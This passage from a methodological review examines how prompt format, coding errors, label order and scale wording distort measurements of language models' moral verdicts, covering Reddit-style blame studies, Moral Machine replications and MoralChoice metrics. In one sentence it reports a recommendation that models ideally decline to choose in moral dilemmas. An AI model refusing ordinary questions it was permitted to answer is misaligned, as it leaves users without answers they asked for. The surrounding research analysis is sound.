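| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Moving the instructions, which adds no deliberation, changed almost exactly as many verdicts as asking for the explanation first. Much of the 22.8% may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to the layout of the prompt rather than the model thinking again. Longer reasoning didn't remove that sensitivity, as four reasoning models from the same period still had an overall flip rate of 19.4%.

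The choice of posts probably raised all these rates, because it underrepresented the most stable verdict, which was blaming the other party. The researchers selected 25 posts for each of four verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's first answer, and left out "not enough information". In the full collection, models blamed the other party in 55.6% of cases. In the larger sample of 1,200 texts, which included reworded posts, 40.5% of these verdicts changed across the four prompts, compared with about 80% for each of the other three. At these rates, about 71% of verdicts would change if all four were equally common, and about 58% would change if models blamed the other party as often as in the full collection.

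The post-alone prompt also made the answers more lenient. Models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of answers to the standard prompt and in 9.2% of replies to the post alone. Another 21.0% of the replies to the post alone gave no verdict, compared with 0.2% when the explanation came first and 2.0% when the instructions were moved. Many of the replies to the post alone offered sympathy and practical advice.

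If answers without a verdict count as flips, they could account for about 21 of the 55 percentage points. The other 34 points would be changes from one verdict to another, or 43% of the replies that gave a verdict (34 / 79). So abstention alone can't explain the difference between the prompts.

Posts on this forum usually ask whether the narrator is "the asshole", so most still asked for a judgment even without the instructions. The standard prompt describes the model as a tool for evaluating dilemmas and presents the post as someone else's text, but when the post is sent alone, the narrator appears to be the user. In that case, a model that judges the narrator to be at fault might be less likely to say so.

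### Errors in transcription

Suppose a model writes this about Dana: "Throwing the switch would save more lives, and I'd understand if she did it, but nobody could blame her for freezing." One coder might record a verdict for throwing the switch, another might record that both courses are permissible, and a third might find no verdict. If a coder misclassifies the answer, the model's judgment appears to have changed when it hasn't.

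In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two people independently coded 100 replies, a sample that deliberately included extra ambiguous ones. Their agreement across the five categories was 66.1% (kappa = 0.57). They often disagreed about whether a reply blamed the narrator alone or everyone, and whether it cleared everyone or gave no verdict. Agreement rose to 88.7% (kappa = 0.76) when the categories were reduced to whether the narrator was at fault.

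The model that coded the full set did worse on the five categories. On the 59 replies left after the researchers removed duplicates, it matched one person's codes 47.5% of the time and the other's 55.9%, while the two people matched each other 67.8% of the time. It recorded "no verdict" for 40% of the replies, compared with 15% to 19% for the people. If it overused that category as much on ordinary replies, the true share without a verdict would be about 8% to 10% instead of 21%. This correction is rough because the checked replies were unusually ambiguous.

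Coding errors also raise the flip rate. Let f be the share of verdicts that really changed and a the share of replies that the coder classifies correctly. If errors are spread evenly over the four wrong categories, then:

apparent flip rate = 1 − [(1 − f) × a + f × (1 − a) / 4]

Suppose that sending the post alone really changed 22.8% of verdicts, no more than asking for the explanation first. The apparent rate would be 54% with a = 0.56, almost the 55.0% in the table, and 37% with a = 0.8. The coder was probably more accurate on ordinary replies than on the ambiguous ones, and a mismatch with one person isn't always the coder's mistake. Still, an unknown and possibly large part of the 55% comes from transcription.

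The evidence for the shift towards leniency is stronger. The model coder agreed well with people about whether the narrator was at fault (kappa = 0.79 to 0.90). Across the 1,200 texts and four models, sending the text alone changed the verdict on the narrator from at fault to not at fault in 775 cases, and from not at fault to at fault in 100. Random coding errors would be unlikely to favour one direction by almost eight to one. Confusion between "everyone is at fault" and "the narrator is at fault" can't explain the shift either, because these counts treat both as verdicts against the narrator.

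One category also changed its meaning. In the fixed format, the fifth option meant that the post lacked facts needed for a judgment, but the coding instructions also used it for replies that gave only advice or a summary. A question about what the girlfriend said first and a suggestion of couples therapy therefore go in the same category, although only the question indicates that more information is needed.

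The researchers could measure the coder's accuracy without running the models again, because each answer to the standard prompt already includes a verdict and a paragraph of explanation. They could give the coder only the explanation and compare its code with the model's verdict. A mismatch would mean either that the coder had misread the explanation or that the explanation didn't support the verdict, and people could read the mismatches to find out which. It would also help to clarify which model did the coding, since the paper names GPT-4.1-mini in one place and Gemini in another.

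### A required decision in the model's own words

Huang also used free text but still required a decision. In one of his 12 prompts, which began "You must decide. What would you do?", he asked for a single course of action in the model's own words and ruled out answering with yes, no or a letter. He gave the prompts to 21 of his 23 configurations, leaving out Haiku 4.5.

Two judge models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, separately recorded whether each reply chose the course with the better consequences, chose the course that follows a moral rule, or made no clear commitment. Both judges found a commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. Huang made 24,720 calls in total and recorded refusals separately. Even if none of the missing replies had committed to a course, the share would still be about 91%.

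The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. In the 22,471 cases where both found a commitment, they never disagreed about which course the model chose. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a course. Swapping the order in which a judge saw the two courses changed none of 2,257 committed verdicts, and replacing the judge's labels with neutral ones changed none of 1,123.

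The two model judges could agree and both be wrong, especially since both came from model families that were also tested. Huang therefore coded 120 difficult replies himself without seeing the judges' codes. He and the Claude judge agreed on direction in all 91 cases where both found a commitment. He disagreed with the GPT judge about direction once, and on a second reading he decided that this reply had not committed to either course. He agreed with the judges less often on whether a reply committed at all, 87.9% of the time for Claude and 78.3% for GPT. These replies were chosen from near the line between committing and not committing, so agreement on typical replies should be higher. A second human coder would make the check stronger.

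The high commitment rate shows that models follow an instruction to decide, but not that they have a settled view, because a model that picked one of Dana's options at random would also commit itself every time. Better evidence of a settled view is that the stances models took in free text correlated with the stances from their ratings. Huang calculated this correlation across dilemmas for each configuration, and the median was 0.87. The free-text stances correlated equally strongly with the stances from yes/no answers after he had cancelled the effect of the wording.

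This is good evidence that the three methods measure something in common. It is also a little surprising, because the prompt quoted above asks what the model would do, and people often answer that differently from a question about what is acceptable. Models may distinguish between the two questions less than people do, or the change in question may shift all their answers by a similar amount, which a correlation wouldn't detect.

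The question can also still affect answers given in free text. Huang never changed the story, so any preference for the course mentioned first would affect every free-text reply. Because the model must name a single course, it still can't answer that both are permissible.

### Why the two results differ

At first sight, one study shows that free text changes most verdicts and the other that it preserves them. But Huang removed only the fixed answers, such as "yes", "no" and "A", whereas the post-alone prompt removed the fixed answers and the instruction to reach a verdict. The studies differ in several other ways too:

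| | *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to decide | None, beyond any question in the post | Required |
| Material | Everyday conflicts told by one of the people involved | Dilemmas with two stated courses of action |
| What the coder looks for | Who is at fault, in five categories | Which course the model chose, or no commitment |
| Models | Four, none newer than early 2025 | 21 configurations, most of them newer |
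| Comparison | Flip rate against a labelled verdict | Correlation with ratings |

The last row makes the results look further apart than they are. A high correlation leaves room for verdict reversals. If both sets of stances followed a bell curve centred on zero, the share of dilemmas with stances on opposite sides of zero would be:

share = arccos(r) / π

For r = 0.87 this is about 16%, or three of 18 dilemmas. In the Reddit study, the answers on whether the narrator was at fault were opposite in 875 of 4,800 comparisons (775 + 100), or 18%. Leaving out replies without a verdict would raise this to perhaps 23%. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because Huang averaged over many replies and the Reddit figure compares single ones. But they suggest that much of the contrast between "55%" and "0.87" comes from the number of categories, the abstentions and the choice of statistic.

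Almost all the reversals in the Reddit study favoured the narrator. This direction may be a real difference, and Huang's correlation can't rule it out. Comparing the average stance in free text with the average from the ratings would show whether free text also moved the stances in his study in one direction.

To find out which of the changes matters, an experiment should vary the answer format separately from the demand for a verdict, with the same posts and models throughout:

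| | Verdict required | Verdict optional |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | "Choose one of these verdicts." | "Choose one of these verdicts, or choose 'no verdict'." |
| Own words | "Decide who is at fault. Answer in your own words." | The post alone |

If models blamed only the narrator about 38% of the time in both prompts on the left and about 9% of the time in both on the right, the demand for a verdict would explain the difference. If the figure fell to 9% in both free-text prompts, even when a verdict was required, the fixed answers would explain it. If the figure fell only when the post came alone, the cause would be either the combination of the two changes or something else about that prompt, such as the lack of any instruction.

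The experiment should also present each post once as the user's own story and once as a stranger's. If models blame the narrator less only when the narrator is the user, tact is a better explanation than the format or the demand. The same coder should transcribe every answer, including the explanations that accompany fixed answers, so that coding errors don't affect only the free-text half of the comparison.

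Giving Huang's dilemmas to the same models under the same four prompts would test whether the material matters. Dana's dilemma asks which of two courses to take, so a reply that names one is easy to code. When flatmates quarrel, both may be partly at fault, and a sensible reply could be hard to assign to a category even if the model's assessment of what happened is clear. If the required free-text verdict matched the fixed one for the dilemmas but not for the quarrels, neither the format nor the demand for a verdict alone would explain the difference between the two studies.

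## What a match between model and human verdicts shows

When a language model answers moral questions the way people do, it is tempting to conclude that the two share moral views. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. Most of these evaluations tested whether models could match human judgments about carefully chosen scenarios. The inference from matching answers to matching verdicts has three premises:

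1. People's answers measure their moral verdicts.
2. The model's answers measure its moral verdicts.
3. Equal verdicts produce equal answers in people and in the model.

The conclusion that verdicts agree wherever answers agree doesn't strictly follow from the three premises. The third premise lets a researcher infer different verdicts from different answers. To infer the same verdict from the same answer, she also needs different verdicts to produce different answers, and many formats don't allow this. Someone who thinks Dana must throw the switch and someone who thinks she may throw it or not will both answer "yes" to "Is it permissible?". So a match on a coarse question shows only that both verdicts fit the same answer.

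### Whose verdict is the human answer?

Researchers usually compare a model with the average human answer, which may be a verdict that no participant gave. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, participants rated how moral it was to hand one employee over to smugglers to save the others. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), 29.7% answered 1 and 33% answered 5, 6 or 7. ChatGPT answered 2, which is close to the first group's answer but contradicts the second's, and no single rating could match both.

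This objection is weaker when people mostly agree. In the same scenario, 63.5% gave the lowest rating to shooting the employee and only 2.7% gave the highest, so averaging loses less information. Researchers can also manage order effects, like the one O'Hara and colleagues found for trolley dilemmas, by varying the order between participants. The first premise is therefore reasonable for acts most people agree on, but for contested acts a researcher should compare the model with the whole distribution of answers.

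### When labels determine the model's answers

The second premise fails if something other than the story determines the model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025) found this problem when they retested a prominent comparison between models and people in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*.

The comparison used the Moral Machine, an experiment by Awad and colleagues (2018) about how a self-driving car with failed brakes should act. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned its scenarios into text. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which was "better for autonomous driving", and the model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". He used many such choices to calculate the strength of each model's preferences, such as for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. He concluded that most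 models shared the human preferences for sparing humans and larger groups. Unlike the human participants, most models also preferred to spare less fit people, and models tended to be more uncompromising than the participants.

Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with Llama2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and got virtually identical results. They then presented the same 50,000 pairs of outcomes with the labels swapped, the outcomes swapped, or "Case 1" and "Case 2" replaced with "(A)" and "(B)". With the letters, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

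A model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences if each kind of character appears equally often under each label. But in pairs that differed in the number of people, Takemoto's program put the option that spared the larger group first 75% of the time. A model could ignore the scenarios and always choose the first option, and it would still seem to prefer larger groups by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. If it always chose the second, it would seem to prefer smaller groups by the same amount.

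This explains the reversal well, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. With the original labels, Llama2-7B-chat chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers. If that slight preference for Case 1 were the only influence, the imbalance would produce an apparent preference of about (0.53 − 0.47) × 0.50 = 0.03 for larger groups, so a much larger preference must have another source.

Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested eight models. One version of OLMo, an openly available model, chose Case 2 in 99% of its answers. GPT-4 and the other larger models had more consistent preferences, but these differed substantially from Takemoto's results on many dimensions.

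They then gave four of the models 16 forms of each prompt: eight versions, each with both sets of labels. Three of the versions were the original and the two swaps. Two others had different kinds of separator, one had a question mark at the end of the instruction, one replaced "better for autonomous driving" with "better for you", and one told the model never to start a reply with "I", which was meant to prevent refusals.

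| Model | Average flip rate, Case 1/2 | Average flip rate, (A)/(B) | Same answer in all 16 forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama3.1-70B-Instruct | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier claims about models' moral preferences do not hold up, and the evidence for this is strong for these models. They also conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas, but this is harder to establish from flip rates.

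One reason is sampling noise. The models ran at temperature 0.6, and the table of flip rates gives no figure for repeating an unchanged prompt. For Llama3.1-70B, the two separators, the question mark and the order about "I" produced flip rates between 10.9% and 11.7%. Such similar rates from different changes suggest that most of these flips were random. If every answer had a 6% chance of coming out the other way, two runs of the same prompt would differ about 11% of the time, and all 16 answers would match in 37% of cases. The observed share was 12.6%, so the form of the prompt mattered too. Swapping the "Case" labels alone changed 37% of this model's answers.

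Changing the wording to "better for you" also arguably changes the question, since what is better for the respondent may not be better for autonomous driving.

Finally, a model may flip because it has no preference between the outcomes. If two groups differ only in gender, a respondent who thinks gender is irrelevant has no reason to choose either, so a label could easily change the answer. Llama3-8B's flip rate was highest for gender (67%) and lowest for the number of lives (45%). This analysis counted a case as flipped unless three answers all matched, so random guessing would produce a rate of 75%. Oh and Demberg take rates around 50% as evidence that the model couldn't tell the outcomes apart, but since those rates are below 75%, the content of the scenarios probably had some influence, especially when the number of lives differed.

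Oh and Demberg also ran a test with a clear answer, in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama3.1-70B averaged 99.4% correct across the prompts with the "Case" labels and 94.1% with the letters, while Llama2-7B-chat averaged 89.5% and 51.3%. The larger model could evidently follow the instructions, so its instability came mainly from the dilemmas. This is consistent with their explanation, but also with indecision.

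Oh and Demberg recommend balancing the options so that each kind of character appears equally often in each position, testing several prompts, and reporting how much the results vary. They also warn against describing models as if they had human values, and say that models should ideally decline to choose in such dilemmas. Only Llama2-13B-chat behaved this way, mostly replying that it could not choose, but they excluded it from their results because it gave so few valid answers.

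All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Huang's results for newer models support the second premise more strongly, since stances from ratings and from free text correlated at a median of 0.87. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality correlate with one another as expected from theory. But agreement between questionnaires doesn't show that the scores predict verdicts about particular acts. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), cites work by Nunes and colleagues that found a systematic gap between the principles models state and the judgments they make. Researchers therefore need to test the second premise for each model and set of vignettes.

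### Measurement invariance

The third premise is an assumption of measurement invariance, the condition that equal views produce equal answers in the two groups. *Position* (2025) argues that without it, comparisons between populations are not valid. Psychologists often write the relation between a view and an answer like this, with separate values of ν and λ for each question:

answer = ν + λ × view + error

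The intercept, ν, is the expected answer when the view is at zero. The loading, λ, is how much the expected answer rises when the view gets one unit stronger. Under strong invariance, both are the same for the two groups. Metric invariance, a weaker condition, requires only the loadings to be the same.

Suppose people and a model condemn breaking a promise equally, with a view of 3 on the underlying scale, and λ is 1 for both. If ν is 2 for people and 1 for the model, people answer 5 and the model answers 4. A researcher who compares these ratings would wrongly conclude that people and the model disagree. She could still compare differences between acts, because both give a rating one point higher when they condemn an act one unit more strongly.

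To test for invariance, researchers estimate these values in each group and check whether they differ. That requires many respondents with different views. A thousand runs of one model don't provide them, because the runs differ mainly through random sampling. Using many models is better, but their answers may differ because of how they handle the format rather than their views.

Evidence from people doesn't carry over to models either. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about values such as loyalty and equality. Aksoy reports that the questionnaire's developers demonstrated measurement invariance across human populations in a project that covered 25 populations. This supports comparisons between, say, Japanese and French respondents. But respondents rate how well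 each statement "describes me", and it isn't clear what a model's rating of itself refers to.

There is also evidence against invariance. In Meyer and colleagues' study, scores on opposed sets of statements rose and fell together for models but not for people. Different intercepts alone would not produce this result, so it counts against even metric invariance, at least on those questionnaires.

*Position* concludes that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. But its main example is a personality test, and a question about one act needs fewer assumptions than a score for a general trait. A test made only for AI also couldn't show whether models and people agree. Using the same question for both groups removes one obvious source of non-invariance but leaves others, such as a model always choosing (B).

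### Five acts

A made-up example shows the effect of using different questions. Suppose people rate how wrong five acts are, a model rates how forbidden they are, and a researcher counts a rating of 5 or more as condemnation.

| Act | People: "wrong" | Model: "forbidden" | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Yes, neither condemns it |
| B | 4 | 3 | Yes, neither condemns it |
| C | 5 | 4 | No, only people condemn it |
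| D | 6 | 5 | Yes, both condemn it |
| E | 8 | 7 | Yes, both condemn it |

The correlation is exactly 1, because the model's rating is always one point lower than people's. But people and the model give the same verdict on only four of the five acts. Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62.

Despite this level shift, we can still conclude that the model puts the acts in the same order as people, with gaps of the same size between them. But we can't conclude that the model is more lenient or that it accepts act C. If the word "forbidden" lowers everyone's ratings by a point, people asked with that word would also have given act C a 4. If the word makes no difference, the model is more lenient.

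The same shift can also hide a disagreement. If the model had given the same ratings as people, and "forbidden" lowers ratings by a point, the model's views would be harsher than theirs.

A real comparison found a similar difference between two kinds of match. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They sorted the answers into three classes, depending on whether respondents chose to break the rule more than 60% of the time, 40% to 60% of the time, or less than 40% of the time. They also added details that might justify breaking the rule, such as vivid suffering, and correlated the resulting changes in the models' answers with the changes in people's.

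GPT-4o-mini's verdicts fell in the same class as people's on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B's on only 35%. But when the researchers added vivid suffering to the dilemmas, the changes in OpenHermes's verdicts correlated more closely with the changes in people's, with a rank correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. With only 20 dilemmas, that difference could easily be chance. Still, a model can be sensitive to the same details as people and often reach different verdicts.

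The middle category also means different things for people and models. The study would count an undecided model as matching an evenly divided group of people who are each sure of their views.

### What people and models were asked

Some of the earliest comparisons used categories rather than ratings. Sauter and Schirmer mention ETHICS and Delphi, both from 2021, as typical. ETHICS includes short first-person stories, each labeled by whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. The "not clearly wrong" label covers debatable, permissible and heroic acts alike, so a match on it reveals little about how a model judges the act. Delphi, a system trained on a large collection of people's ethical judgments, could class an act as good, bad or neither. Those classes are closer to Malle's evaluations than to judgments of permissibility, and they don't show whether a good act is required.

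Later work mostly used ratings. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM the first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings from a version of GPT-3.5 with existing human ratings. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gave 21 models short vignettes that Clifford and colleagues had written for people.

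| Study | Question for people | Question for models |
|---|---|---|
| *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* | How relevant a consideration is, or agreement with a moral statement, from 0 to 5 | The same, with the answer labels varied at random |
| Aksoy | How well a statement "describes me", from 1 to 5 | The same |
| Dillion and colleagues | Ratings from five earlier papers | A rating from very immoral to very moral, shown from −4 to 4 |
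| Kirgis | How serious a moral violation is | "How wrong this behavior is", from 0 to 4 |
| Takemoto | How a self-driving car should act | Which of two cases is "better for autonomous driving" |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Which of two actions to choose | The same choice, in three question forms and both orders |
| *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* | How moral an option is, from 1 to 7 | The same |

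The two questionnaires don't ask for verdicts on particular acts. Someone can consider emotional suffering highly relevant to right and wrong and still approve of an act that causes some. Scoring can also differ even when the question is the same. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* asked each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. A model that answered 5 in 26 runs and 0 in the other 24 would score 5, although its average answer would be 2.6.

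*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave people and models the same scale, but it also describes the ratings as judgments of "acceptability". An option can be perfectly acceptable without being "very moral". This doesn't change whether the two sets of ratings match, but it does change whether a match shows agreement about what is moral or about what is acceptable.

### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

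Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and average human ratings of 464 scenarios, which ranged from shouting at a waiter to rescuing a person from an oncoming car. The researchers checked that the model hadn't just memorised the scenarios, and correlations stayed above 0.93 for different genders and age groups in one of the datasets. They considered ratings an improvement on earlier tests that only asked whether an act was immoral, because those tests would give murder and lying the same label.

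However, a model can get a high correlation from very coarse distinctions when the scenarios range from terrible acts to admirable ones. Suppose the human ratings are evenly spread, and a model sorts the scenarios correctly into k equal groups but gives every scenario in a group the same rating. With equally spaced ratings, the correlation is:

r = √(1 − 1/k²)

If human ratings were spread evenly and a model only sorted the cases correctly into two equal groups, bad and good, its answers would correlate with the ratings at 0.87. With three equal groups, the correlation would be 0.94, almost as high as the 0.95 published for GPT-3.5. The real human ratings were probably not spread evenly, and GPT-3.5 probably made finer distinctions than three groups, but the correlation alone doesn't show that it did.

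Pooling scenarios from different sources makes it harder to tell whether the model distinguished minor violations from serious ones. One source, *Impression formation stimuli*, contained 160 statements about what "Person X" did, designed to range from morally positive to morally negative. Another source, Clifford and colleagues' vignettes, describes violations that people rated for seriousness. Correlations within each source would be more informative.

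GPT-3.5 and people also disagreed about particular acts. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Someone interested in verdicts would want to know about these disagreements, but they hardly affect a correlation across 464 scenarios.

Before the test, GPT-3.5 received 16 example scenarios from the collection about Person X. Examples can show a model how people use a scale, which makes the third premise more plausible. But they can also turn the task into predicting human ratings, and a model could predict people's verdicts accurately without agreeing with them.

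Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study by Grizzard and colleagues, which compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings again correlated highly with people's, but clearly differed from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts more favorably than people did, and bad acts more harshly.

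Those 52 gaps need not be 52 different verdicts. If a model rates good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people do, each act stays on the same side of the midpoint, and only the neutral acts are likely to move into another category. In the equation above, the loading is higher for the models, which violates even metric invariance but need not reverse a verdict.

The university also reports that one model used nine different scores and the other 16, while the human ratings had 57 different values. This comparison is less fair because the human values are averages, and a single person answering in whole numbers on a nine-point scale could use at most nine. It matters more if a model gives the same score to two acts that people rate very differently, which the university says also happened.

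*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that small edits that changed an act's meaning shifted people's ratings much more than the models'. A high correlation between model and human ratings on one set of scenarios may therefore not hold for slightly different ones.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that research on moral psychology needs human subjects. Dillion and colleagues were fairly cautious themselves, calling their result "just one anecdote" and suggesting that researchers use models mainly to refine ideas, try out questions and check results from people. They also noted that each model can act as only one participant.

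### Differences that a level shift can't explain

Kirgis's comparison is more useful for checking whether models judge as severely as people do, because the questions put to each were both about how serious a violation was. The models ranked the groups of vignettes in roughly the same order as people did. On average, though, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. Larger and more capable models generally differed more from people.

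A uniform shift in ratings can't produce this pattern. If the models simply preferred low numbers, for example, all the differences would be negative. The results are therefore better evidence that moral views differ than a single overall gap would be.

The word "wrong" could still explain part of the pattern. The survey also included breaches of social norms, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Most models gave these an average rating of about 0, lower than people did, while the models from Meta and xAI rated them at least as severely as people did. In O'Hara and colleagues' experiment, adding "morally" sharply lowered people's ratings of sloppy eating. Perhaps most models take "wrong" to mean "morally wrong" without the adverb. Testing both wordings on both people and models would help check this.

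Scoring also differed between models. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results, without dividing by the total probability. Suppose a model gives 3 a probability of 0.60, 2 a probability of 0.25 and 4 a probability of 0.05. The formula gives 2.5, but dividing by the total of 0.90 would give about 2.8. The error is small when the three ratings receive nearly all the probability. Because it lowers ratings, it can't explain why models rated some violations higher than people did, but it could make the OpenAI models' low ratings for loyalty violations slightly too low.

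The strength of a model's preference is harder to compare with a group's than with one person's. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that GPT-4 models mostly had preferences in the same direction as people's, but often stronger. For sparing humans over pets, the models scored above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. In a choice between the two, a score of 0.6 means saving the humans 80% of the time. If 80% of people always save the humans and 20% always save the pets, each person has a stronger preference than the model, even though the group's score is lower.

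### When different terms are harmless

Using different terms doesn't always invalidate a comparison. Among O'Hara's four adjectives, the largest overall gap in people's ratings was 0.36 points on a nine-point scale, and the gap between "wrong" and "forbidden" was 0.22. If a model and people differ by three points, the choice among these adjectives probably doesn't explain the difference, unless the wording affects the model much more than it affects people. Comparing "blame" with "wrong" is riskier when the stories vary the outcome, as is comparing "should" with "permissible" when people consider some of the acts optional.

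How much the mismatch matters also depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the two questions need to have in common |
|---|---|
| The model ranks the acts as people do | Any effect of the different wording leaves the order of the acts unchanged |
| The model responds to the same facts as people | Neither term makes a fact relevant that the other leaves out |
| The model condemns the same acts as people | Condemnation begins at an equivalent point on both scales |
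| The model is harsher or more lenient than people | Equal views receive equal numbers |

A psychologist who wants to order draft vignettes from mild to severe before testing them on people needs only the first claim. A correlation with human ratings is good evidence for that claim if the correlation holds within the range of severity she cares about. Someone choosing a chatbot to advise people on whether an act is wrong needs the third claim, and should check how often the model's verdicts match people's, especially on acts near the cut-off. In the example above, the correlation of 1 wouldn't help a user who asks about act C.

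## Designs that separate a moral view from the way it was asked

To check whether a model's moral verdicts match people's, a researcher needs an estimate of the model's stance that doesn't depend on one question form. The simplest designs measure only random variation in the answers. Others measure how much the question form changes the answers, and the most demanding test whether it changes people's and models' answers in the same way.

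### Repeating one question

Running the same prompt repeatedly can't show how its wording affects the answers, because the wording never changes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about models that grade other models' work. If a grader makes the same error every time, researchers can't tell from its scores alone whether they reflect that error or a real difference between the answers.

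Extra repeats also stop helping quickly. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Žatuchin where increasing the runs from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. If repeats reduce only random variation, extrapolating from those two figures gives a coefficient of about 0.366 for an unlimited number of runs. In coding tests, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same task, so another run often added little new information.

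Some repeats are still necessary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per condition and points out that a study with only one can't estimate its own noise. Without repeats, a researcher who gets a different answer after changing the form of a question can't tell whether the new form or chance caused the difference.

### MoralChoice

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, varied the question form and averaged the answers. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 clear scenarios, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. Another 680 are ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. (The paper gives the total as 1,767, but the two sets add up to 1,367.) Each scenario comes with two actions and three question templates:

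| Template | Question | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | Which of the following would you do? | A or B |
| Repeat | Which of the following would you do? | The chosen action, word for word |
| Compare | Do you prefer [one action] over [the other]? | Yes or no |

The researchers used each template with the actions in both orders, making six forms. They gave these forms to 28 models at temperature 1, collecting five answers per form for clear scenarios and ten for ambiguous ones.

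Their main measure is the marginal action likelihood, the probability that a model chooses an action when the form is picked at random:

p̄ = Σ p(z) × p_z

Here p_z is the probability of choosing the action under form z, and p(z) is the weight of that form, which was 1/6 for every form. Presenting the actions in both orders cancels simple answering habits. A model that always answers "A" or "yes" chooses each action half the time, so each action's likelihood is 0.5.

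A model that is undecided under every form also gets 0.5. To separate the two cases, Scherrer and colleagues used entropy, which is 0 when a choice is certain and 1 when it is evenly split:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average of H(p_z) over the forms, called QF-E, measures how uncertain the model is within a form. Question-form consistency, QF-C, measures how well the forms agree:

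QF-C = 1 − average of KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

KL(p_z ‖ p̄) = p_z log₂(p_z / p̄) + (1 − p_z) log₂[(1 − p_z) / (1 − p̄)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when a form gives the same probability as the average and grows as the two move apart. Three invented models show how the measures work:

| Probability of choosing the first action under the six forms | p̄ | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 under all six | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
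| 1 under three, 0 under three | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 under three, 0.1 under three | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With equal weights, H(p̄) = QF-E + (1 − QF-C), so the uncertainty in the average is exactly the sum of the uncertainty within question forms and the disagreement between them.

In the clear scenarios, most models strongly favoured the commonsense action. Six of the smallest were much less certain on average across the question forms. Three of these, from OpenAI, were certain under each form but inconsistent across forms, while the other three, from Google and BigScience, were consistent but uncertain. The average alone would not have shown this difference. Some answers about games and sport were surprising. For example, at least seven models strongly preferred faking a foul in basketball to playing fairly.

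In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain. Seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clearer preferences, typically equivalent to choosing one action about 80% of the time. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely with one another (correlations of at least 0.75). Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences caused this, but didn't test it.

All 28 models are now obsolete, and their uncertainty isn't a good guide to how newer models answer. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 later models some of the ambiguous scenarios in the same six forms. For 19 of the 22, the median probability of breaking the moral rule was below 0.5, and newer releases from most companies followed the rules more firmly.

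Some later work drops the averaging. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) adds irrelevant material to MoralChoice scenarios, but the prompts in its appendix use only the A/B template, so a distractor's effect could depend on that template. Separately, Didenko and colleagues criticize MoralChoice for not reporting whether the models keep the same ranking when the conditions change.

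### The generalizability coefficient

QF-C shows whether a model's choice in a scenario is stable. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological measurement, provides a coefficient for judging whether another set of question forms would put the dilemmas in the same order.

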